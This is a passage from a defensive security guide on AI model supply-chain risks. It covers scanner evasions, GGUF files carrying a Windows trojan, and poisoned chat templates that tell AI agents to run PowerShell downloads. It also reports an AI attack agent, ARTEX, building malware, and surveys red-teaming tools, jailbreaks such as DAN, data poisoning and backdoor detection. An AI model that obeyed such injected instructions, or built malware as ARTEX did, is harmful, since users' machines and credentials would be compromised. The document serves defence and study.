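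JFrog reported three more flaws in PickleScan in June 2025, all rated critical. Two arose because PickleScan and PyTorch read files differently. PickleScan used a file's extension to decide how to read it, while PyTorch used the contents. PickleScan also stopped scanning an archive if its checksums were wrong, but PyTorch still loaded it because it doesn't verify checksums. The third flaw was in the blocklist, which matched a dangerous module's exact name but not its submodules, so PickleScan labeled imports from those submodules "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". The maintainer fixed all three in version 0.0.31 that September.

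Liu and colleagues searched systematically for cases where scanners and AI frameworks handle the same file differently. Of the 43 frameworks they examined, five can end up loading a pickle, through 22 different routes in total. A pickle may sit inside a ZIP archive, a compressed file or nested archives, and the framework unwraps each layer before loading it. The researchers put a blatant attack, a direct call to a system command, at the end of each route. All four scanners they tested missed it on 19 of the 22 routes. The best scanner handled the other three, some only partly. The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that still loads, and seven of these worked against all four scanners.

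Most of the 19 routes are hard to remove because they exist for ordinary reasons. Joblib, a library for saving Python objects, offers compression because model files are large, and PyTorch still opens an archive type it stopped producing years ago, so that old models keep working. The Keras maintainers closed one route, but the TorchServe team regarded a similar one as an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one route in its NeMo toolkit and postponed another for a year, saying it could not fix the second "without rendering the application unusable".

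Liu and colleagues tested PickleScan 0.0.26, so later versions may do better on some cases. They found none of these evasions in the 100 most popular models, so the evasions probably pose little risk today to a company that downloads only well-known models.

JFrog recommends removing a model file if the scanner stops for any reason. That would have dealt with the broken pickles and bad checksums, but it doesn't help when a scanner fails to recognize a pickle inside its wrapping, because the scanner then reports no error. A restricted loader avoids this problem because the program that checks each import is the same one that would carry it out. Fickling can also apply its allowlist during loading. For the document sorter, the engineer should leave PyTorch's weights-only mode on. If the file is among the 15% that won't load that way, the engineer can look for a safetensors version, or open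 the file once on an isolated machine and save its weights in that format.

### A program after the weights

Safetensors and GGUF files contain no pickle, so moving to them almost eliminates attacks that run at loading time. But attackers are already using GGUF in other ways.

On 26 November 2026, the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found the five malicious GGUF models mentioned in the opening section. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. The five models came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) presents the findings, but its title overstates them. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün acknowledges,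 and downloading or even running one of these models was not enough to infect a computer.

An account named Mir2k published two of the five, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. It created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected other developers to release. The other two contained "uncensored" models, which lack the usual refusals. Each model file had a Windows program of about 11 megabytes attached to its end. According to ThreatRoundup, once running, the program steals browser passwords, records keystrokes, targets cryptocurrency wallets and mines cryptocurrency when the machine is idle.

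A GGUF file can carry a hidden program after its last tensor. The header lists where each tensor begins and ends, and the serving software loads only those parts of the file. It doesn't read anything after the last tensor, so data stored there doesn't affect the model or trigger a warning. The hidden program can't run unless something else extracts and starts it.

The chat templates in both models were clean when Mir2k uploaded them. A few days later, on 26 November, the day of the scan, Mir2k replaced them. The new template added a system message telling the model to begin every answer with a particular command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. A user who pasted that command into PowerShell would extract the program from the model file and run it. People who had downloaded the models earlier had the program on their disks without the system message.

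According to ThreatRoundup, neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert about the files. The files contained no pickle data for the pickle scanners to examine. In one of the two models, Mir2k had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognizes.

A scanner that parses GGUF can catch the attached program by comparing the file's actual length with the length its header implies. Suppose the header shows that the weights begin 6 million bytes into the file and that the last tensor ends 4,400 million bytes after that. The file should then be 4,406 million bytes long, apart from a little padding. If it is 11 million bytes longer, it contains data that the model does not use. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, makes this comparison and can also write a clean copy with the same weights.

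Safetensors prevents the trick because its loader requires the tensors listed in the header to fill the file exactly and rejects any file with bytes left over. GGUF loaders could in principle adopt the same rule, but it would not address the problem with the templates.

### Instructions in the chat template

The second account, timdedid, used only the template in its three models, with no attached program. Whenever a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive instructing any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download a script from a website and run it. Almost any user would trigger this within a few questions, but it could do harm only where someone had given the model permission to run commands.

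Storing a model's weights as safetensors doesn't protect against a poisoned template, because the template is in a separate text file, usually the tokenizer's settings or a file of its own.

Neither account's template needed to break out of the software that runs it. Many serving programs run templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. This protects the server, but the template can still add text to the conversation, which is its normal function. The model then acts on that text, which the user never sees in the chat window.

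Fogel and colleagues, whose short poisoned templates the opening section described, had shown earlier in 2026 that this attack works widely. By Düzgün's account, they tested it on 18 models and four serving programs. Some of their templates stay dormant until a chosen phrase appears, and others take over an agent's tool calls, which is essentially what timdedid did some months later. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, more than a year before the attack appeared on the hub.

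Scanning templates is harder than measuring file lengths. ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün's scan parsed 572,184 templates without running any. A scanner can look for conditions that depend on what the user typed, or for text that mentions shell commands. But legitimate templates also contain conditions, and some add a default system message. An instruction to recommend a particular supplier would contain nothing that looks technical. No list of forbidden words will cover everything an attacker might ask a model to do, so five detections in 3.27 million repositories may well be an undercount.

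The invented company has an easier task than the hub because it runs only one model, whose template is short enough for an engineer to read. It can compare the volunteer's template line by line with the one the original developer published and ask about every difference. Better still, it can keep its own reviewed template and have the serving software use that instead. ThreatRoundup recommends this option, and llama.cpp, a common program for running GGUF models, supports it. A poisoned template in a new download would then have no effect.

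A scan of Mir2k's templates on 25 November would have found them clean, but a server that fetched the latest version two days later would have received the poisoned ones. The company therefore has to pin the exact version it scanned and scan again whenever it changes versions.

### Code beside the model

Safetensors also does not protect against custom Python code in a model's repository, which the `trust_remote_code` setting is supposed to block. An AI agent used such code in an attack on 24 November 2026, two days before the Malspark scan. JFrog's researchers discovered the attack, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes it. A new account published what looked like a tuned version of a small Llama model. The repository's configuration file directed the loading library to the attacker's Python code, which collected passwords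 and access keys from the machine. Two pickle files had the same code, and the chat template contained code meant to escape its restricted engine.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it. It stole that machine's secrets and posted them to Hugging Face. These included an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the code's author was ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out attacks, running on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who deployed the agent.

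Safe defaults would have stopped most of this. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks the two pickles, and Transformers runs templates in a sandbox that blocks the escape attempt, though some serving programs don't sandbox templates. The custom Python code runs only for users who have turned on `trust_remote_code`, unless a flaw in Transformers bypasses the setting. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported such a flaw in June.

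The agent also uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how a loader would respond, and five hours after the first model it published another that contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for this one. The attacker's code was in ordinary Python files, and the repository had no pickles for a pickle scanner to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

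The stolen data went to a Hugging Face repository as a normal upload. A company that limits which outside addresses its servers can contact would probably have allowed the connection, because the servers need to fetch models from Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from the hub but blocking them from uploading to it.

### What a clean scan is worth

If gguf-radar finds nothing in the invented company's GGUF file, the company knows that the file has no unexplained bytes after the last tensor and that the template matches none of the patterns the tool looks for. If an engineer has also read the template, the company can be fairly confident that it contains no hidden instructions. For the document sorter, a clean result from PickleScan means only that one version of the scanner, with the blocklist it had that day, found nothing in the parts of the file it managed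 to read.

The company should record each scan's result and any errors, along with the file's hash and the scanner's version. When a scanner is fixed, as PickleScan was in version 0.0.31, the company can use these records to find which models to scan again.

None of these tools examines what the weights make the model do, so a backdoor there would pass every one of them.

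## Testing a model's behaviour with automated attacks

Even if every file in a downloaded model passes a scan, engineers still won't know how the model responds to an attack. They can find out directly by attacking it before anyone else does, and a behaviour scanner automates this. The scanner sends the model a large set of test attacks, identifies which replies count as failures, and reports how often the attacks worked.

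### One run of garak

garak is a widely used free scanner of this kind, maintained by NVIDIA. A run starts with a target, which according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* can be anything from a bare model to a full application with filters and tools around it. The company's engineers could point garak at the GGUF file or at the address their staff use. The results may differ a lot, because a request to the staff address also passes through the system prompt and any live filters. Testing the complete assistant is more realistic, but a run on the bare model shows how much the company is relying on those filters.

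The engineers then choose the attacks. The current version of garak, 0.18.0, has more than 190 sets of attacks, which NVIDIA calls probes. They cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks, malware, misinformation and many other problems. One old jailbreak, DAN, tells the model to play a character with no rules and to tag the character's answers. Before sending a prompt, garak can also translate, paraphrase or encode it. By default it collects five replies to each prompt, which helps because a model that refuses once may comply the next time.

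A detector checks each reply for one kind of failure. The DAN detector described in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* searches for the tag that the DAN prompt tells the model to write. This search takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. But it would wrongly record a failure if a model wrote the tag and then refused, and it would miss a failure if the model complied without writing the tag.

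Finally, garak calculates the attack success rate, the share of scored replies in which the attack worked. For a set of 60 prompts, garak collects 300 replies, five per prompt, so 12 successful attacks give a rate of 4%. Garak marks the set as failed if even one attack succeeds.

The 12 failures behind that 4% might come from 12 different prompts, each of which worked once in five tries, or from three prompts, two of which worked every time. garak's *Reporting* describes another measure, hit@k, an estimate of the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k tries. Here hit@5 is 20% if the failures come from 12 prompts and 5% if they come from three, although an attacker would probably prefer the two prompts that always work. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) repeat each attack many times to estimate its own chance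 of success. The company should likewise look at the counts for each prompt.

A team testing a model with garak should also check how many replies garak managed to score, because garak leaves unscoreable replies out of the attack success rate. The testing tool in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, similarly leaves out attacks that crashed the target, which the toolkit's *Reading the report* counts as neither breaches nor successful defences. Leaving these cases out is the right choice, but if most of the attacks crashed the target, a rate of 0% could be based on only a handful of replies.

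garak also grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5, both absolutely and relative to a set of other recent models. The relative grade can mislead. As garak's *Calibration* acknowledges, a model can score far above average on an attack and still fail most of the time, because the other models fail even more often.

### Conversations and tools

Many attacks need more than one message. Cankurt reports in *Garak* that version 0.15.0 added a multi-turn jailbreak called GOAT and a test for agents called Agent Breaker. Agent Breaker matters more to the invented company because its assistant has three tools.

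For Agent Breaker, the engineers describe the assistant's purpose and tools in a settings file, or let garak ask the assistant what tools it has. A separate attacking model then looks for a weakness in what each tool does and writes an attack. If the attack fails, the attacking model reads the earlier attempts and tries an improved version in a new conversation. By default, it gets up to five attempts per tool, so 15 for this assistant, and stops when one works. The test is off by default, so an engineer who runs garak with its standard settings may not have tested the tools at all.

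garak has a model judge from the assistant's replies whether an attack succeeded. An assistant might say that it had sent an e-mail when it had not, or send one without mentioning it. The company should therefore run the test with a dummy mailbox and check what arrives there.

PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI red team, includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for attacking a system by hand, and a Python framework for building custom tests. The scanner runs ready-made scenarios, much as garak does, but in the framework an engineer can combine any set of prompts with any attack strategy, target and scoring method. Engineers can also stack converters that rewrite a prompt or turn it into a Word document.

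This flexibility helps in testing for attacks like the hidden line on the supplier's web page, because PyRIT can send prompts to targets other than models. In Microsoft's example, PyRIT places malicious text in a storage account, and the model under test reads it later. The company could similarly plant an instruction in a test document, ask the assistant an innocent question about the document, and see whether it follows the instruction. Such a test copies the attack the company has most reason to fear, though building it takes longer than running garak.

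Giskard, an AI testing company, sells a scanner that includes tests of an agent's permissions. Giskard's *Excessive Agency (OWASP LLM 06)* lists one test that tries to make an agent use functions beyond its authorization and another that tries to get data the user should not be able to reach. At the invented company, such an attack might be a salesperson persuading the assistant to open the payroll folder. According to Giskard's own announcement, *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming* (Rivera Campos, 2025), the scanner adapts its attacks during a conversation. If one of these attacks works, the company should fix the permissions rather than train the assistant to refuse, because a search tool that checks the employee's own access rights can't open the payroll folder however persuasive the request is.

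### When the detector is wrong

All these tools need a detector to decide whether an attack worked, and the detector's mistakes affect the reported failure rate. Suppose the company collects 1,000 replies, of which 20 are real failures, and the detector catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the good replies. It flags 18 failures and 49 good replies, so the report shows a failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies are fine.

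If an update halves the number of real failures to 10, the reported rate understates the improvement. It falls only to about 5.9%, because most of the reported failures were false alarms.

An engineer who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

In this example, the corrected failure rate is (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 2%. When failures are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change this result a lot. If the false positive rate were 6% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be about 0.8%. garak's confidence intervals account for a detector's errors where these have been measured, and are otherwise calculated as if the detector were perfect.

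Some of garak's detectors are unreliable. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 categories of garak's attacks on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored each reply twice, once with garak's default detectors, most of which match patterns in the text, and once with a language model, Grok-4.1. The two scores differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six.

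To estimate which was right, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in those 22 categories independently. The default detectors matched its labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. The averages conceal large differences between categories:

| Attack category | Default detector matches reference | Grok-4.1 matches reference |
|---|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 66% | 92% |
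| Malware generation | 21% | 95% |
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Encoded prompts | 72% | 74% |
| Replay of leaked text | 88% | 79% |

The default detector for misleading claims was wrong 98% of the time. The default detector for leaked text did better than Grok-4.1, probably because comparing strings is a good way to recognize a known passage. Replacing every default detector with Grok-4.1 added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, but replacing only 17 of them gave slightly better results.

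These figures depend on GPT-5.2 grading the replies correctly. It agreed with a human on 93% of 200 replies, but the human was the paper's first author, and a language model may share blind spots with the model it is grading. The study also used garak 0.13.2, so some of the detectors may have improved since. The disagreements are still far too large for either problem to explain.

Language models are unreliable judges too, especially of replies to deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful. Human labelers found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its other statistics fit the counts.) On a balanced sample of these replies, four other automated judges did little better than chance.

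The title is somewhat too strong. The sample included only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so it left out all the plain refusals that almost any judge would classify correctly. Judges' accuracy over a whole scan would be much higher. But a scan's reported failures are the replies that some judge has flagged, so the finding still casts doubt on the attack success rate.

Asking several judges to vote doesn't solve this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. In Erez and colleagues' test, a majority vote of three models was right 88% of the time, slightly less often than the best of the three alone.

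Microsoft had similar trouble with PyRIT. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT's model judges flagged harmless replies that sounded dangerous and missed harmful ones that contained disclaimers and polite words. PyRIT stops a multi-turn attack as soon as the judge scores it a success, so a false alarm also ends an attack that might have worked later. Microsoft's team spent months building a collection of several hundred human-graded replies, which anyone can now use to test a judge.

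The invented company can do a smaller version of this. garak logs every reply it scores as a failure, and the engineers can read all 67 in an hour or two. They should also read a random sample of the passes, because a short log of failures could also mean that the detector missed most of them.

### What zero failures means

If engineers send 300 test attacks and none works, the true failure rate could still be above zero, because 300 attempts may be too few to trigger a rare failure.

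If the model fails with probability *p* on each attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 74%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. At 2% it is about 0.2%, so a clean result would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to take as the upper bound the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

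(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this bound. It means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, at most about one test run in twenty would find no successful attacks. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

Most of the company's 100,000 daily requests are unlike the test attacks, because staff mainly ask about contracts. If every request were like the test attacks, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 0.001%, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

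The engineers have to calculate this bound themselves. By default, garak estimates confidence intervals with bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies. If all 300 results are passes, every sample is also all passes, so the interval shows no uncertainty.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 trials are independent, and garak's usually are not. If they consist of 60 prompts with five replies each, and the model tends to treat a prompt the same way every time, the repeats add little information. If all five replies always agree, the company has in effect run only 60 trials, and the upper bound is 4.9%. Detector errors also weaken the result. If the detector catches only half of all failures, the bound for 300 independent trials doubles to about 2%.

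### An attacker doesn't pick prompts at random

The most important limit on the bound is that it applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test attacks. A pollster can generalize from 300 voters because they are chosen at random, but an attacker looks for an input that works and then keeps using it. If one phrasing in a million gets past the model's training, random testing will almost never find it, but an attacker who does find it will succeed every time.

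An attacker can succeed through persistence alone. If a model fails on 1% of tries, an attacker who makes 300 independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A low failure rate per try in testing therefore doesn't show that the model can withstand repeated attacks.

A fixed test attack uses the same text on every run, while an adaptive one, as in Agent Breaker, changes in response to the model's replies. Fixed attacks are easy to run and repeat, but developers can train a model to refuse them. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* points out that a perfect score on a public set of prompts therefore doesn't show that a model is secure, although a low score does show weaknesses. For a rigorous test, it recommends using people who interact closely with the particular model and look for something new.

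An adaptive attacker can always start with the public list, so the fixed attacks give at best a lower limit on what such an attacker can achieve. It is hard to measure how much more the attacker could achieve, largely because of the detector errors described earlier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a method called Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the characters of a prompt and sends up to 10,000 versions. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless replies, it would produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 such replies. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it ranked last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

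The same study followed several attacks as they adapted and found that people did not consistently rate the later replies as more harmful than the earlier ones. Adapting may still have helped the attacks, because people rated only replies that a judge had already flagged. An attack could have produced flagged replies more often without each one being more harmful. Still, a reported jump from, say, 10% to 60% under adaptive attack should come with human checks before anyone relies on its size.

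A clean result from an adaptive scanner needs similar caution. If Agent Breaker finds nothing, the company knows only that one attacking model failed five times on each tool. garak's default attacker is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. An attacker with a stronger model and a few days may well do better. The engineers can change the attacking model and the number of attempts. The extra testing seems worthwhile for a tool that sends e-mail to outside addresses.

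### Comparing one version with the next

Automated attacks are most useful for checking whether an update has made a model easier to attack. Programmers call this a regression test. The company runs the same attacks on the old and new versions, with the same system prompt, settings and detectors, and compares the results. The attacks don't need to represent everything an attacker might try, because the test only checks whether attacks that used to fail now work.

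Switching to a newer model is a reason to test again, because the newer model isn't necessarily safer. In an example from NVIDIA, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded attacks than an older GPT-3 model, probably because the older model was worse at decoding them. Quantization is another reason to test again, because the developer's own results are for the uncompressed model.

A small difference in the number of failures between two versions of a model is weak evidence of a real change. If the old version fails on 12 of 300 independent attacks and the new one on 15, chance easily explains the increase. A rise from 12 to 30 would be hard to explain by chance, and the engineers should find the cause before they release the update to staff.

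Detector errors matter less when comparing two versions of a model, because many of them affect both results, but they don't cancel completely. If a new version phrases its refusals differently, a detector that looks for the old phrases will report a rise in failures that didn't happen. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that the accuracy of model judges varied with the model being judged. The engineers should therefore read the replies to every prompt whose verdict changed between versions, usually a small number.

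The comparison also fails if the test has changed. The company should use the same version of garak, and the same judge model if there is one, for both runs. PyRIT computes a hash from the settings that affect a judge, such as its model, instructions and temperature, so engineers can tell whether two sets of scores came from the same judge. garak's relative grades are less suitable because NVIDIA occasionally changes the set of comparison models, so a grade can change even when the company's model has not.

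The set of attacks should grow over time. When NVIDIA's testers find an attack that works, they can store it in garak and try it on other models. The invented company can do the same with its own incidents and near misses, starting with the hidden line on the supplier's page. After a few years, it would have a collection of attacks that outsiders haven't seen and developers haven't trained their models to resist, so passing these tests would be better evidence of a model's security than passing the public ones.

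Passing these tests would still show only that the model withstood attacks somebody had thought of. The tests would not detect a backdoor like the one in the opening section unless one of the attacks happened to contain its trigger.

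## Searching model weights for planted backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally unless its trigger is in the input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a rule for the probability of a reply *y* to an input *x*:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if the trigger is in x, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

Testers are very unlikely to send the trigger by chance. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and many have more, the invented company could try every one-token trigger in eight hours at its normal rate of 100,000 requests a day. Trying all of the roughly one billion two-token triggers would take 28 years, and trying all 33 trillion three-token triggers would take 900,000 years. Filling each prompt with a thousand random tokens would test nearly a thousand three-token sequences at once, but the search would still take about 900 years.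 The trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues use most, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, is five tokens long.

A backdoor is easier to find when the attacker has been careless. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of that trigger and found that a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a very small model, though results varied in larger models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could also work. A careful attacker can prevent this by training the model to ignore near misses.

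No list of strings would cover every kind of trigger. A trigger can be a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, as *Lethe* (2025) describes. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also cites backdoors whose trigger is spread over several messages, and one that becomes active when somebody fine-tunes the model.

### How little poisoned data it takes

An insider at the developer could plant a backdoor, and so could a stranger whose web pages end up in the training data. Earlier researchers assumed that the stranger would need to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

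Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

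Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and of little use to an attacker, so the researchers also tested a more harmful backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.) Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. A large training set is evidently not much protection, though nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents would be enough for a much larger model or a subtler backdoor, and a developer's filters might remove some of them.

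### Reconstructing the trigger

Models tend to memorize poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits this. It needs only the model's files and enough computing power to run the model. It doesn't need the training data, a clean copy for comparison or any knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the chat-template text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, and the output often resembles its fine-tuning examples. A backdoored model frequently outputs poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied text.

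It then looks for recurring fragments by grouping similar outputs, keeping short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joining those that overlap. This leaves a manageable list of candidate triggers instead of trillions.

Next, the scanner places each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary questions *p* and calculates a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

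A low score is suspicious. *A* is the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate, meaning how heavily the model draws on the candidate when it processes those tokens. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the question. *H* is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which falls when the reply becomes nearly fixed. *D* measures how probable the model's normal reply remains when the candidate is present. The other three symbols are weightings the researchers chose.

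Finally, the scanner compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten best candidates. If a candidate makes the replies to 24 different questions nearly identical, or more than doubles the rate of insecure code, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the cases it missed, either the fragment search had failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger had not scored among the top ten. In one of the cases it detected, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still set off the backdoor.

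These results are good, but the 47 models contain only two different backdoors, each with one trigger. Thirteen clean models are also too few to measure the false positive rate. By the calculation used earlier for 300 test attacks, zero false alarms on 13 models is compatible with a rate of up to 21%. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the researchers did not test whether a model also repeats 250 poisoned documents mixed with billions of others in its original training data.

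The two comparisons in the last step are suited to detecting fixed replies and insecure code, but neither would help the invented company detect a recommendation to pay a fraudulent invoice. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users can add their own comparisons, but the company would have to guess what an attacker wants. It could at least have an engineer read the ten candidates, because an invoice code among them would be suspicious.

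The method depends on the model writing out its trigger, which it may not do if the trigger is based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner, which samples differently. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers from a model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew the harmful behaviour.

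### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

If an attacker adds a backdoor by fine-tuning, the change must be in the difference between the old and new weights. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses that difference to identify what to monitor.

For a matrix of weights *W*, they calculate

ΔW = W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest. Each *u* is a direction in which fine-tuning has made the layer shift the model's activations. The method takes the directions from the 20 largest parts of the change to each of two matrices in every layer.

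The model then processes ordinary traffic while the monitor measures how closely its activations line up with each direction and records the highest and lowest values. The monitor flags any later request with a value outside these ranges. Requests containing a trigger are often flagged because the trigger pushes the activations much further along one of the directions than ordinary text does.

The false positive rate falls as traffic accumulates. If *n* similar requests arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 requests, that is 2%, as long as the kind of traffic stays the same.

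Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained a trigger, with fewer than 1% false positives. In the ninth, a model with several triggers, it flagged only 27% of prompts before the model began to reply and 67% of conversations by the end. Zhong and Raghunathan blame the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary traffic. But when they repeated the training with rarer words, the figures rose only to 53% and 70%, so the common words are probably only part of the cause.

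The results also depend on the quality of the test models. In an earlier version of the study, poor training data left some of the backdoored models incoherent, and for one type of trigger the monitor flagged only 56% of conversations. With better data, the monitor flagged all of them.

To use this method, a company needs clean weights from before the fine-tuning. A backdoor that was already in the original model is in both sets of weights, so it cancels out in the subtraction. An attacker who knows about the method can also shuffle the order of the model's internal dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the subtraction meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the difference between the two sets of weights would then be suspiciously large.

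The method is also of little use for inspecting a model before anyone relies on it. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and found directions that corresponded to emoji, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They acknowledge that such an audit can reveal a backdoor only if the conversations include its trigger. At the invented company, the monitor could at best flag the first request that mentioned the invoice code.

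Two papers from November 2026 describe attempts to find backdoors in the weights before any trigger arrives. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The models were small and old by current standards (one was GPT-2-medium), and Khilar found that attackers can defeat the statistic by training against it.

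*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of how the weights changed. Its survey of earlier detectors shows that many first need labeled examples of clean and backdoored models. One such detector, TRACE, reached an AUROC of 0.72 even with these examples. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored case as more suspicious than a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5.

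### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may close some of these gaps, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no detector can close all of them. The paper considers a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants a way to get any application approved by altering it slightly, and the bank must not be able to discover this.

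Their first result covers a bank that can only test the classifier. The firm adds a signature check that treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the amounts, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's decision. Anyone who found an application on which the altered classifier behaved differently from the original would have forged a signature. Secure signatures exist if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography assumes they exist. The construction works for any classifier, but Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

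Their second result covers a bank that has everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of model, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The bank prescribes a method called random Fourier features. The classifier has one hidden layer, whose weights *g* are random draws from a bell curve and never change. Training sets only the output weights *w*. The decision depends on whether the sum of *w*ᵢ·cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)) is positive or negative.
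2. A cosine changes sign when its input moves by half a cycle. If a secret vector *k* moves every term by about half a cycle, adding *k* to any application *x* reverses the decision.
3. The firm can draw the weights *g* so that such a *k* exists, while they still look like draws from a bell curve.
4. Telling these draws from honest ones means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. That is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.
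5. No efficient algorithm can solve these lattice problems. This is the cryptographic assumption. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
6. The firm does everything after the random draw honestly. An efficient test that could tell the finished classifiers apart could therefore also tell the draws apart, so there is no such test.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common activation function. This construction assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is computationally hard to solve.

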